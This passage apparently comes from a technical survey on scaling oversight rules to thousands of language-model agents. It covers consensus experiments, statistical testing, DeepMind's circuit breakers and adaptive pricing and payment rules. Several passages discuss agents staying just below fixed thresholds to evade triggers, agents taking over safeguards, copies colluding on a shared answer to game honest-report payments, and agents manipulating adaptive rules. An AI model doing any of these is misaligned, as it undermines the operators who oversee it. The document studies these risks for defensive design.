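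The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 70B (one agent out of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama 2 70B (16 out of 24), depending on the model and on which name the group already used. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent. Ashery and colleagues tested only one group size for each model, so it is unclear whether overturning a convention among 10,000 agents would take 200 of them, or many more or fewer.

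Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the number of agents in a group from 2 to about 10,000. To make this practical, they recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate the agents. Larger groups were more likely to settle on one particular word, and above a certain size they almost always did. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

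For one pair of words, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other. Testing fewer than six agents would have led to the wrong prediction for larger groups. Agents in these games chose between only two words, and agents with real tasks have many more ways to behave.

Older experiments had found a size beyond which agents stop agreeing at all. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone's opinions and chose again. Let m be the lead of one opinion as a share of the group, so that a split of 55 to 45 gives m = 0.1. The probability that an agent chose that opinion was roughly

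½ × [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is 1, an agent that sees a split of 55 to 45 joins the larger side about 55 per cent of the time, so the lead doesn't grow. If β is 3, it does so about 65 per cent of the time and the lead builds up.

For the whole group to agree in a reasonable time, β has to be above about half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is 1.2 for ten agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups need a higher β, but for most models β fell as the list got longer. Agreement became impractical at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. All of these models are out of date, and the trend suggests that current ones would have higher limits.

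*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to how models read the list of opinions. They recognise a strong majority at any length but have trouble detecting a weak one when the list is long. This explanation may be incomplete, because De Marzo and colleagues had found no comparable weakness when they asked models only to count. The limit applies to agents that have to reach agreement by themselves, and a voting rule avoids it if a program counts the ballots.

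Agreement can also fail in much smaller groups. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested whether agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small model, could agree on a whole number. They often failed even when all of them were honest, and larger groups did worse. Adding a conventional algorithm to filter the proposals each agent considered restored agreement. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), which also studies agreement on numbers, finds that most failures come from never reaching a decision rather than reaching a bad one. The two failures could be equally harmful for an oversight rule that needs agents to agree before it stops something.

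### Incentives and choices in larger groups

An incentive can weaken as a group grows, even if the rules stay the same. In a public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the players. A player who contributes gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In either group, everyone would end up with two units if all contributed. To give players in the group of 64 the same incentive as those in the group of four, the game would have to multiply contributions by 32 instead of 2.

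Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this game and two others in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote selfish and cooperative strategies as programs, which played one another. The study simulated a population of 512 users who tended to copy more successful players. When the games had 64 players, selfish strategies took over and the group as a whole did badly. The programs were fixed, so live agents that can reconsider or negotiate might do better.

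*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) varied the number of players from three to eight while keeping each player's return at 0.4 units per unit contributed. Its main results about how agents' behaviour responds to social norms changed little, either in this test or when the wider community grew but group size stayed the same. This suggests that the incentive and the number of immediate partners may matter more than the total population, although its groups were much smaller than those of Willis and colleagues.

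More agents also mean more options to choose from. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, 100 agents ordered food for customers from 300 restaurants, each with its own agent. The number of agents stayed fixed while the number of search results varied. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of suitable orders minus the price of all orders) fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many were listed.

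In a separate test, agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. If newer models still do this, sellers in a larger market would gain more from answering quickly than from making a good offer, and their rush to answer first could produce bursts of traffic.

### No test of one rule from tens to thousands

No published experiment appears to hold one oversight rule fixed while a population of language-model agents grows from tens to thousands. Helm and colleagues came closest with their control chart for up to 100,000 simulated agents, but they used simple programs in place of language models. Reid and colleagues describe oversight saturation as part of a framework for thinking about risks, but they do not measure how it changes with the number of agents.

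*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) applied fixed audit checks to real models, but with at most about 50 agents. The agents, all running on a small Llama model, passed reports along a chain, and the last one decided 32 financial cases. One check tested whether the system gave the same verdict when it repeated a case. With the model's usual randomness, 91 per cent of a single agent's verdicts matched its most common one, compared with 79 per cent for ten agents. With the randomness turned off, the single agent and the ten-agent chain each gave the same verdict every time, but they disagreed with each other on half the cases. An auditor relying on this check would have missed that adding agents changed the decisions.

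A stricter check required the figures and recommendations to match at every step. A single agent passed in 25 per cent of cases, and the larger systems never did. Much of this drop may occur simply because more steps create more chances for a mismatch. If each step has an independent 90 per cent chance of matching, ten steps all match 35 per cent of the time and fifty steps all match 0.5 per cent of the time.

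Most of what earlier sections say about thousands of agents therefore rests on arithmetic or on evidence from other kinds of systems. The growth in false alarms, the amount by which summed rate limits exceed capacity, and the false stops caused by a small fixed quorum are all calculations, so their accuracy depends on their assumptions. Experiments have measured some of the inputs, such as how reviewers tire and how often models make the same mistakes. The evidence on retry storms comes from cloud services, and that on circuit breakers from financial markets. Moltbook had enough agents but no controlled comparison.

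Cost is one reason for the gap. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used nearly 40 times as many, so the largest AI companies could probably afford a test with thousands of agents.

### Where larger groups were safer

In some experiments, adding agents helped. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) tested groups of 5, 10, 15 and 20 agents solving the same part of a task, with an attacker controlling 20 per cent of one group. Attacks succeeded slightly less often in larger groups, although the number of hostile agents rose from one to four.

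*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) models a group of agents that includes one hostile agent that never changes its position. Each agent's opinion is a mixture of its own starting view and what its neighbours think. If the hostile agent is persuasive, it can take over the group. Adding harmless agents makes this harder, as long as they hold on to some of their own view. Agents that only average what they hear eventually drift to the position of a neighbour that never moves.

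Both results are about an attacker who controls a minority, not about a flaw that every copy shares.

The clinic in *Worse Together* had the largest teams of the four settings, but some did almost as well as a single agent. When each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, GPT-5.6-terra teams succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time and the single agent 89.9 per cent. Clear procedures helped even more. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent when every agent had instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. The single agent succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time, but without those instructions.

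Large populations may also be easier to predict. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, small groups could settle on either word by chance, but nearly all groups above the critical size settled on the same one. The result for 24 agents might differ between runs, whereas an operator who knew which word large groups settle on could plan for it.

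## How can a rule be tested for more agents than the test holds?

Most operators can't run thousands of agents to test a rule, so they have to extrapolate from a smaller trial. Suppose ten agents take 70,000 actions in a week and never take a certain harmful one. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The harmful action could then happen as often as once in about 23,000 actions, and at that rate 10,000 agents would take it about 430 times a day.

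An operator needs 3 million actions without an event to show that the event's rate is below one in a million. Ten agents take 300 days to perform that many actions, while 10,000 agents take about seven hours. The operator can therefore find rare events fastest in the full population, but they also do the most damage there.

### How many agents and rounds reveal a weak correlation?

Weak correlation is similarly hard to see in a small trial. Take the customer-service agents again, and suppose the operator records how many files each of N agents opens in each of T rounds, with one round an hour. Correlation shows up in pairs of agents, and N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If the true correlation is zero, the trial's estimate of it will typically be off by

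1 / √[T × N(N − 1)/2].

Ten agents form 45 pairs, so after 100 rounds the typical error is 0.015. That is too large to tell a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

Suppose the operator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01, and accepts a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one that doesn't exist. A standard test compares how much the average varies between rounds with how much agents differ within a round. It requires:

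| Agents | Rounds | Counts collected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,900 | 19,000 |
| 30 | about 230 | 6,900 |
| 100 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 300 | 9 | 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 20,000 |

A test with ten agents needs about 1,900 rounds, which take about 11 weeks if the rounds are hourly. The six weeks mentioned earlier give only about an even chance of detection. If the operator counts each day's mistakes instead of each hour's files, 1,900 rounds take more than five years.

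The cheapest trial has a few hundred agents. Adding agents can't fully replace running more rounds, because some influences, such as a busy hour, affect all the agents together. One busy hour is only one example of a shared influence, however many agents there are.

The table also assumes that rounds are independent. If a slow database affects the agents all day, 24 hourly rounds provide little more evidence than one. Talking to one another can also make agents less independent. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of a Qwen model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and then answer an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted by about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies with the same instructions and no discussion.

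Copies that wrote private reflections instead of talking showed about three quarters of this shift, and the remaining difference could be chance. Much of the shift may come from working for a long time, whether or not the copies talk. But agents in one conversation share its history, so Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each interacting group as a single observation. By that standard, a test of 100 agents that talk to one another requires 32 separate runs, and 32 hours of one run would not be enough.

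### When behaviour changes in kind

Once an operator has measured a correlation, the variance formula predicts its effect at any population size. Other changes are harder to extrapolate. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied players who repeatedly choose among a fixed set of moves. The payoffs are random but stay the same throughout the game. Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it each round:

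new score = (1 − α) × old score + expected payoff against the others' current strategies.

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). A high α means players forget quickly, and a high β means they strongly favour moves with high scores.

If players forget quickly enough, their strategies settle into one stable pattern. With longer memories, players in competitive games can keep changing strategy forever, usually chaotically. When there are many moves to choose from, p players settle only if α/β is above roughly √[e(p − 1)], where α is how fast they forget, β is how strongly they respond to their scores, and e is about 2.718. This threshold is about 5 for ten players and 165 for 10,000. Players who only just settle in a group of ten would have to forget about 33 times as fast, or respond to their scores about 1/33 as strongly, to settle in a group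 of 10,000.

Players with shared interests usually settle into a pattern, but if their memories are long, they have many patterns to settle into. Two runs of the same team could therefore end differently. Chaotic games can also look calm for a while. In three-player games, Sanders and colleagues found long periods of steady payoffs followed by periods of large swings, so a week's trial might cover only a steady period.

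Sanders and colleagues could simulate only two to five players, because a game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs. For larger groups, they calculated the result by assuming an unlimited number of moves. With five players, this calculation predicted more instability than the simulations showed.

The players are also very different from language-model agents. They know every payoff, never communicate, and are directly affected by everyone else in the game. A language-model agent usually deals with a few others and follows instructions, although its notes and memory can change what it does. We therefore can't conclude from the study that 10,000 such agents will behave chaotically. But the study shows that a small group can be stable when a larger group of the same learners is not, so a stable trial with ten agents is weak evidence that 10,000 will be stable.

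Some failures can be predicted from a rule's design. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) predict a mechanism's effect by multiplying how often it comes into play in a decision by how much it then changes that decision. In one of their simulations, an agent that had been treated badly told four others, chosen at random. When the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions informed by such a report fell from 75 to 1.3 per cent, and punishment almost disappeared. A public record kept the share at about 93 per cent. In a test with language models, a similar word-of-mouth mechanism led to ten punishments among eight agents but did not affect any of the 945 decisions made among 64 agents.

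An oversight rule that relies on agents to warn one another has the same weakness. An agent that warns four others reaches 44 per cent of the other agents in a group of ten, but 0.04 per cent in a group of 10,000. The method is less exact at predicting the population at which a mechanism will fail. For one published model, Wu and Xiao predicted a population 2 to 2.5 times too small, which is still accurate enough to help an operator choose which sizes to test.

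### Staged trials, deliberate faults and replays

Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute in Australia, recommend starting in an isolated environment with few agents and a limited set of actions, then adding complexity as trust in the controls grows. An earlier report from the institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), suggests starting with simple simulations, then moving to a realistic sandbox and finally to a limited real-world pilot. If a stage's results don't match those of the last, the operator should find out why before continuing. The report also warns that people often supervise pilots more closely than the full system, which can hide coordination problems.

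Staged trials are good at revealing trends. At each stage, the operator can divide the variance of the agents' total by the number of agents times the variance of a single agent. If the agents are independent, the result is 1 at every stage. If the correlation between agents is 0.01, the result rises linearly with the number of agents, from 1.09 for ten to 1.99 for 100 and 10.99 for 1,000, so the operator can use the early stages to predict the value for 10,000.

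A straight line fitted to results from smaller tests can't predict a sudden change. In one of Wu and Xiao's simulations, cooperation based on meeting the same partners again collapsed between 20 and 40 agents. An operator who doubles the population at each stage would find the size at which such a collapse happens to within a factor of two, but would need ten doublings to get from 10 agents to 10,000.

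Fault injection means causing failures on purpose. Reid and colleagues suggest making some agents unavailable, delaying replies, corrupting intermediate results and returning contradictory tool outputs. The operator then measures whether the system stops the fault from spreading, makes it worse or recovers. This avoids a long wait for rare events, but it covers only the faults that somebody has thought of.

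The size of the test still matters. Suppose the operator wants to know whether retries could keep overloading the service in the rate-limit example after a short outage. Ten agents normally send 40 requests a minute and can send up to 120 with retries, so they cannot overload a service that handles 50,000. But if the operator cuts the service's capacity to 50 requests a minute, the ten agents can overload it, and their load is in the same proportion to capacity as that of 10,000 agents at full size.

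The small version's normal traffic varies by about 16 per cent from minute to minute, compared with 0.5 per cent at full size, so it would exceed its capacity in about one minute in twenty even without a fault. With 100 agents and a capacity of 500, this would almost never happen.

An operator can also replay recorded traffic. Copying ten agents' records a thousand times produces 10 million actions a day, enough to test whether the monitors, the databases and the people who review alarms can keep up. But recorded agents can't retry or change their plans when a rate limit blocks a request. The operator also has to choose when each copy starts. Copies are almost independent if they start at random times and perfectly correlated if they start together. Real agents are somewhere in between, so a realistic replay requires an estimate of their correlation.

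All of these tests need repeating, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible states also grows combinatorially with the number of agents. Most tests therefore use simplified settings that differ widely from the systems operators later run.

### Simulations with a million agents or more

Simulated societies already contain far more agents than any trial of an oversight rule. *OASIS* (2024) simulated social networks with up to a million agents and compared the results with human patterns such as herd behaviour and the polarisation of opinions. Such totals can be misleading because, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many actions in OASIS don't involve a language model and some agents are inactive at any given time. The survey also describes AgentSociety, a 2025 simulation of city life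 with over 10,000 agents.

Other platforms support similar numbers of agents. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) reports up to 100,000 agents for GenSim and a million for AgentScope. *GenWorld* (2026) is designed for cities of more than 100,000 agents. It notes that another platform saves computation partly by switching off its language models in large runs.

The largest simulation, described in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025), modeled how opinions spread from well-connected agents to their contacts. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate a language model's decisions and used it in place of most calls to the model. To check the neural network, they simulated 10,000 connected agents five times, with its share of the decisions ranging from none to all. Opinions changed over time in similar ways in all five runs.

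That is encouraging for studies of average opinion, but setting an alarm threshold requires more precision. Two versions of a stand-in predicted individual decisions almost equally well, yet their estimates of the overall rate of opinion changes were off by 7.1 and 2.5 percentage points. Even the smaller error is 25 times the false positive rate of 0.1 per cent in the earlier examples, so a stand-in this inaccurate could not estimate how often agents do something rare.

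Stand-ins can also make a population look too steady. When Guan and colleagues repeated the billion-agent simulation, the share of agents holding each opinion varied by at most 0.006 per cent between runs, compared with up to 0.34 per cent in runs with a million agents where a real language model made half the decisions. Population size could account for much of the difference, since independent noise would be about 32 times as large with a thousandth as many agents. But the stand-in also removes the model's own randomness, so an operator who set a threshold from these runs could get many false alarms from real agents.

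Guan and colleagues advise treating their results as hypotheses to test. *AIvilization v0* (2026), which compares a simulated economy with broad patterns in real ones, notes that reviews of the field describe validation and calibration as the central challenge. The survey adds that language models are trained on many descriptions of human societies, so they may reproduce familiar patterns from those descriptions. Operators of AI agents have an easier task in one respect, because their simulation needs to match their agents rather than human society, and they can check it by giving the real model the same decisions.

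### Replacing many agents with their average

A mean-field approximation goes further and uses only the agents' average. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* tested when this works. It fitted simple formulas to several thousand decisions by a DeepSeek model, then used the formulas to simulate populations of any size. Collecting the decisions cost less than a dollar.

The accuracy depends mainly on what the agents can see. If all N agents see the same number, such as the length of a public queue, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it is about 32 times smaller for 10,000 agents than for ten. But if the agents are divided among 20 regions and see only their own region's queue, adding agents stops reducing the error, because it depends on the number of regions. Modelling each region separately largely fixes this. These results held for 12 of 13 sets of decisions from models made by five companies.

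A mean-field model can also miss sharp reactions because it uses averages. Suppose agents send extra requests when their region's queue is longer than 100, and the average queue is 80. The model predicts no extra requests, even though regions with queues of 120 are sending many. In the DeepSeek data, the approximation stopped improving somewhere between 30 and 140 agents for one strongly curved response, but kept improving up to about 25,000 for a nearly linear one. A mean-field model can therefore help an operator predict normal traffic, but it predicts poorly the extreme values that set off alarms.

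### DeepMind's circuit breakers

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for large populations of agents. They argue that AI able to do any task people routinely do might first appear as a network of less capable agents that combine their skills. They want such agents to trade in markets separated from the open internet and real financial systems, with controlled connections to the outside.

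The circuit breakers could respond to a rapid rise in transactions between agents, to one group taking an abnormal share of resources, or to new tools appearing at an unusual rate. A small problem might lead to higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents or parts of the market. A serious one could pause all non-essential activity until somebody has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The passage on circuit breakers gives no numerical thresholds, so whoever builds the breakers has to decide how each trigger should change with N.

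Suppose each agent normally makes one transaction a minute, and a market of ten agents pauses when the total reaches 30 a minute. With 10,000 agents, normal traffic would be 10,000 a minute, so the same rule would keep the market permanently paused. Pausing at an average of three transactions per agent per minute would catch a general surge at either size. But if 100 of the 10,000 agents started trading 50 times as fast as usual, the average would rise only to 1.49. The operator therefore also needs triggers for single agents and parts of the market. A limit that protects a shared database still has to apply to total traffic.

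The effect of a percentage threshold still depends on the number of agents. By chance alone, ten independent agents would reach double their usual total in about five minutes of every day. Ten thousand would practically never do so, and even a 10 per cent rise would be a strong sign that something had changed, unless their activity was correlated.

Resource concentration is already measured as a share, but what a given share means also changes with the number of agents. A limit of 20 per cent is twice an equal share for one of ten agents and 2,000 times an equal share for one of 10,000. One of those 10,000 agents could use 100 times its equal share and still hold only 1 per cent. An operator could use a multiple of the equal share as an early warning and keep the 20 per cent limit for any group large enough to threaten the market. The limit has to apply to all of an owner's agents together,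 since 2,000 agents with equal shares would also hold 20 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying every agent's identity to a verified legal owner, which would make this possible.

A test should count new tools both per agent and in total. The rate per agent shows whether behaviour has changed, while the total determines how many tools reviewers have to deal with. If each agent makes one new tool a month, ten agents produce about one every three days and 10,000 produce about 333 a day.

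Wording also matters if a trigger relies on agents to judge reports about one another. Wu and Xiao found that when agents were told how many participants had reported a partner, they responded to that number, and the stated population size had no detectable effect. When the message also gave the percentage, population size did affect their decisions. An operator could therefore change how a rule scales by editing a prompt.

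Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by slowing down a burst of transactions. They recommend changing triggers that agents can't see. US stock markets, by contrast, publish the price levels at which they halt trading. Hidden triggers are harder to evade, but they prevent well-behaved agents from planning around them.

They argue for controls on the whole market because groups of agents can cause harm that nobody could predict from testing each agent, and can act faster than people can check. They also argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because regulators can observe and restrict transactions between agents more easily than a model's internal reasoning. The circuit breakers would be one of several defences, along with safety standards for each agent, human oversight and legal liability.

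Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this set of defences works well only if its parts fail for different reasons. As with votes, that is unlikely if the same model runs the agents and the monitors. Central control also creates a risk that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, will take over the safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues suggest building prototypes for narrow, well-controlled uses first, which would also give operators data for choosing the missing thresholds.

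## Can oversight rules adjust as the number of agents grows?

An operator who can't test a rule at full scale could use one that adjusts its own numerical settings once the agents are running. Such rules draw on mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules so that participants who follow their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. For example, a congestion charge leads drivers who only want to save money to avoid the busiest roads. Classical mechanism design assumes the designer already knows a lot about the participants. In the adaptive form, the designer starts with little of this knowledge and updates the rule in response to what the participants do.

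Price incentives work only if AI agents respond to them. An agent might do so because it has a fixed budget or because its training rewards it for keeping costs down. An agent that ignores prices needs a hard limit instead.

### A price that adjusts itself

Suppose a shared service charges agents for requests. At a price of p, each agent wants to send 10 − p requests a minute, and the service can handle 5 per agent. The right price is therefore 5. The operator doesn't know this, so every minute the price goes up by 0.1 times the total excess demand, or down if there is spare capacity. With N agents, the rule is

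new price = p + 0.1 × N × (5 − p).

Each update multiplies the distance from the right price by 1 − 0.1N. If the price starts at 4, this happens:

| Agents | Distance from 5 multiplied by | Price, minute by minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 4, 4.5, 4.75, 4.88 |
| 10 | 0 | 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| 15 | −0.5 | 4, 5.5, 4.75, 5.13 |
| 20 | −1 | 4, 6, 4, 6 |
| 30 | −2 | 4, 7, 1, 13 |

The rule is stable only with fewer than 20 agents, so a test with ten would make it look perfect. With 30 agents, the price soon swings between 0 and 15, assuming that neither prices nor requests can be negative. The agents send 300 requests in one minute to a service that can handle 150, and none in the next. The 0.1 is itself a number that the operator calibrated for a small population.

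Dividing the excess by N solves the problem, because the price then changes by the average excess per agent and reaches 5 in one step with any number of agents. But the operator needs to know N. If the true number is more than twice the estimate, the swings return. If the estimate is too high, the price adjusts slowly. On Moltbook, where about 12 per cent of registered agents were active, dividing by the number of registered agents would have closed only about 12 per cent of the gap at each step.

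Limiting each price change is a cruder solution, but it doesn't require counting the agents. If the price can move by at most 1 a minute, it ends up between 4 and 6 however many agents there are, and after that demand never exceeds capacity by more than 20 per cent. However, the limit also slows the response to a sudden surge.

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has used a rule of this kind since 2021. Its base fee for transactions rises when blocks are fuller than a target and falls when they are emptier. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) found that the fee stabilises itself under various conditions but can become chaotic in extreme ones, and that its behaviour depends heavily on the adjustment rate. The default rate of 0.125 lets the fee change by at most 12.5 per cent per block, so a tenfold rise takes at least 20 blocks. A month after the launch, *Transaction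 Fees on a Honeymoon* (2021) found this rate too low for short bursts of demand, when the fee lagged behind, and too high for calm periods, when block sizes oscillated strongly as a result.

### What delays do

In the price example, the operator sees demand immediately. But language-model agents may take minutes to finish a step, so a price will often reflect old information. If the operator sets the price using demand from one minute earlier, the stability limit falls from 20 agents to 10. With exactly 10 agents, the price cycles through 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 5 forever instead of going straight to 5. With a delay of ten minutes, even two agents are too many.

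Even after dividing by N, the operator still overcorrects the price because the data are out of date, so each adjustment also has to be smaller. With a ten-minute delay, the operator can safely change the price by only about 15 per cent of the average excess at a time.

Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, designed a scheme in which network links adjust their prices to coordinate senders despite long and varying delays. Karbowski (2002), in *Errors in Low and Lapsley's article*, found that the proofs of both theorems were incomplete. An operator should therefore test an adaptive oversight rule with realistic delays, even if it comes with a proof.

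### Planning for how agents learn

The price rule reacts to what agents have just done, while a more ambitious rule takes into account what agents will learn from the rule itself. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, tried such a rule on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player gets 1 more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so simple learning programs end up defecting.

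Baumann and colleagues added a planner that could give each player a bonus or a fine after seeing their moves. A bonus of slightly more than 1 for cooperating would reverse the incentive, but the planner had to discover this. Ordinary trial and error is a poor way to do so, because the planner's goal is the players' total reward from the game itself, and its payments affect this only by changing what the players learn. The planner therefore predicts each player's next learning step and chooses payments that maximise

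V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, …, θ_N + Δθ_N).

Here V is the total reward from the game, θ₁ describes how player 1 behaves now, and Δθ₁ is the predicted change.

After 4,000 games, the probability that both players cooperated was 98.7 per cent with the planner and 0.004 per cent without it. The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, it switched to fining defection, which required less intervention because defection was rare. When the researchers turned the planner off for another 4,000 games, the probability fell to 0.48 per cent. An operator who removes a penalty because it rarely applies could see cooperation collapse in the same way. In another game, where neither player gains by defecting on a cooperator, the probability was still 99.6 per cent after the planner was turned off.

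These results depended on the planner having good information. When it had to estimate rewards from play instead of calculating them exactly, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached only 61.3 per cent, and the planner paid out about four times as much per round. The planner could also see the players' internal settings. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may want to conceal these, and leave inferring them from behaviour to later work. The planner also succeeded with ten players, the largest group they tested.

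In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) looked further ahead by using two nested loops. In the inner loop, the rule stays fixed while participants learn to respond to it. The outer loop then changes the rule according to how well the whole learning period went, and the process starts again with new participants. One version uses the participants' inner workings to calculate the change. Another only tries slightly different rules and moves towards those that did better. The two versions were equally successful in 12 two-player games.

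The researchers also trained a rule for dividing a shared fund. Four participants received unequal amounts of money and chose how much to pay in. The fund then grew by 60 per cent, and the rule divided it among them. The trained rule produced higher total payoffs than equal, random or proportional division, both with simulated participants and with people. The experiment with people involved 236 groups, but the researchers had to discard 39 per cent of responses because participants dropped out.

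This rule is fixed before anyone uses it, so it is calibrated for four participants. Training it took 5,000 rounds of the outer loop, each with a new group. An operator could simulate 5,000 groups of thousands of agents but could hardly run them for real, so the result would depend on how closely the simulated agents resembled the real ones.

Newer methods try to learn more about the agents from their behaviour. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) infers hidden traits such as skill. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) learns agents' preferences from noisy responses in settings where actions affect later conditions. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), a language model proposes changes such as adding a statement to every agent's instructions or using a different number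 of communication rounds. The model first reads material from all the agents, so the amount it reads grows with the number of agents, and the paper lists scalability as something to improve.

### Charging agents for their effect on others

A rule may not need to predict learning if it charges each agent for the harm its actions cause others, which economists call a negative externality. Suppose each extra request slows every other request to a service by a millisecond. One more request adds half a second of total waiting when 500 others are in progress, and 50 seconds when there are 50,000. The charge therefore rises with traffic without anyone changing the formula.

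Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, update the charge gradually:

new charge = (1 − β) × old charge + β × current externality.

The externality is the extra cost of an action to everyone minus its extra cost to the agent that takes it. If the charge and the agents' behaviour both stop changing, the agents' self-interested choices also minimise the total cost. The operator doesn't need to know how the agents learn.

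Whether the process reaches that outcome depends on several conditions. For any fixed set of charges, the agents' learning must settle on one stable outcome. The charges must also settle when agents always respond fully to them. Both the agents and the operator must make smaller and smaller adjustments, though not so small that progress stops. The operator's adjustments must shrink faster, so that the agents see almost constant charges while they learn. Maheshwari and colleagues add that frequent changes in incentives often discourage participation. In their model of traffic on a road network, they prove convergence only for tolls that start close enough to the right values.

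Whether the conditions hold can depend on the number of agents. In one of the paper's models, an agent that chooses an activity level x has a cost of ½x², plus a term for the others' activity. If that term is 0.01 times x times the others' total activity, as on a crowded service where agents get in one another's way, the main condition holds for any number of agents. If the term is negative, so that each agent's activity lowers the others' costs, the condition requires 0.01 × (N − 1) to be less than 1. It holds for 100 agents but not for 101, because the agents' own costs then no longer outweigh their encouragement of one another.

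The shrinking adjustments also make the charge slow to respond when the population grows. If β is 1 in the first update, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third, the charge is the average of all past externalities. After 1,000 updates, the charge needs another 1,000 to move halfway to a new level. An operator who expects sudden growth would have to restart the process or keep β constant, and the convergence proof doesn't cover a constant β.

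In general, the operator must also know how much an agent gives up by taking an action. To set tolls on a network, the operator only needs to measure the traffic and how quickly delays increase with it. In other cases, the operator may have to ask the agents, who could gain by lying.

### Paying for honest reports

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to get honest reports from agents when the operator can't check most of them. In its example, agents label pictures as cats or tigers. Looking at a picture costs an agent 0.1, so it might prefer to guess. The operator pays each agent according to whether its label matches another agent's.

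If both agents are right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, they agree on 82 per cent of pictures. Paying 5/32 for a match and charging 5/32 for a mismatch then gives an honest agent an average of 5/32 × (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.1. If the agents are right only 80 per cent of the time, the average falls to about 0.056, and looking is no longer worthwhile. Raising both the payment and the charge to 1 keeps agents honest as long as their accuracy is at least about 66 per cent, but it costs much more.

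The adaptive rule starts with generous payments and reduces them as its estimate of how often agents agree improves. The total overpayment grows roughly as N√T for N agents and T tasks. Quadrupling the number of tasks doubles this total, so the overpayment per task halves. Doubling the number of agents also doubles the total, so the overpayment per agent stays the same. Han and colleagues prove that no adaptive rule that keeps reports honest can do substantially better in the worst case.

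This helps with large populations, but the rule first needs a warm-up period in which an outside expert supplies the right answers. In a simulation with three agents and a million tasks, the warm-up took on the order of 100,000 tasks. A team that can examine 50 cases a day would need about five and a half years to check that many. Han and colleagues chose cautious settings to match their proof, so a practical version might need fewer. The warm-up grows slowly with the population. By their formula, 10,000 equally skilled agents would need about 58 per cent more checked tasks than three agents would.

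The guarantee of honesty assumes that each agent expects the others to be honest and cares only about its current payment. If all agents always answer "cat" without looking, they always match and earn 5/32 each, while honest agents earn only enough to cover the cost of looking. Copies of one model might settle on such a habit without explicit agreement. Choosing the comparison agent at random, as Han and colleagues suggest, can break up collusion between pairs but not a habit that everyone shares. Honest reports can also be wrong, and agents with the same blind spot would be paid for agreeing on a mistake.

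### Can agents manipulate the rule?

An adaptive rule gives agents a reason to influence the data it learns from. In the price example, an agent could ask for one fewer request than it could use in order to lower the price. If there are ten agents and one does this, the price settles at 4.9 instead of 5. If there are 10,000, it settles at 4.9999, so the agent gives up a useful request for almost no reduction in price.

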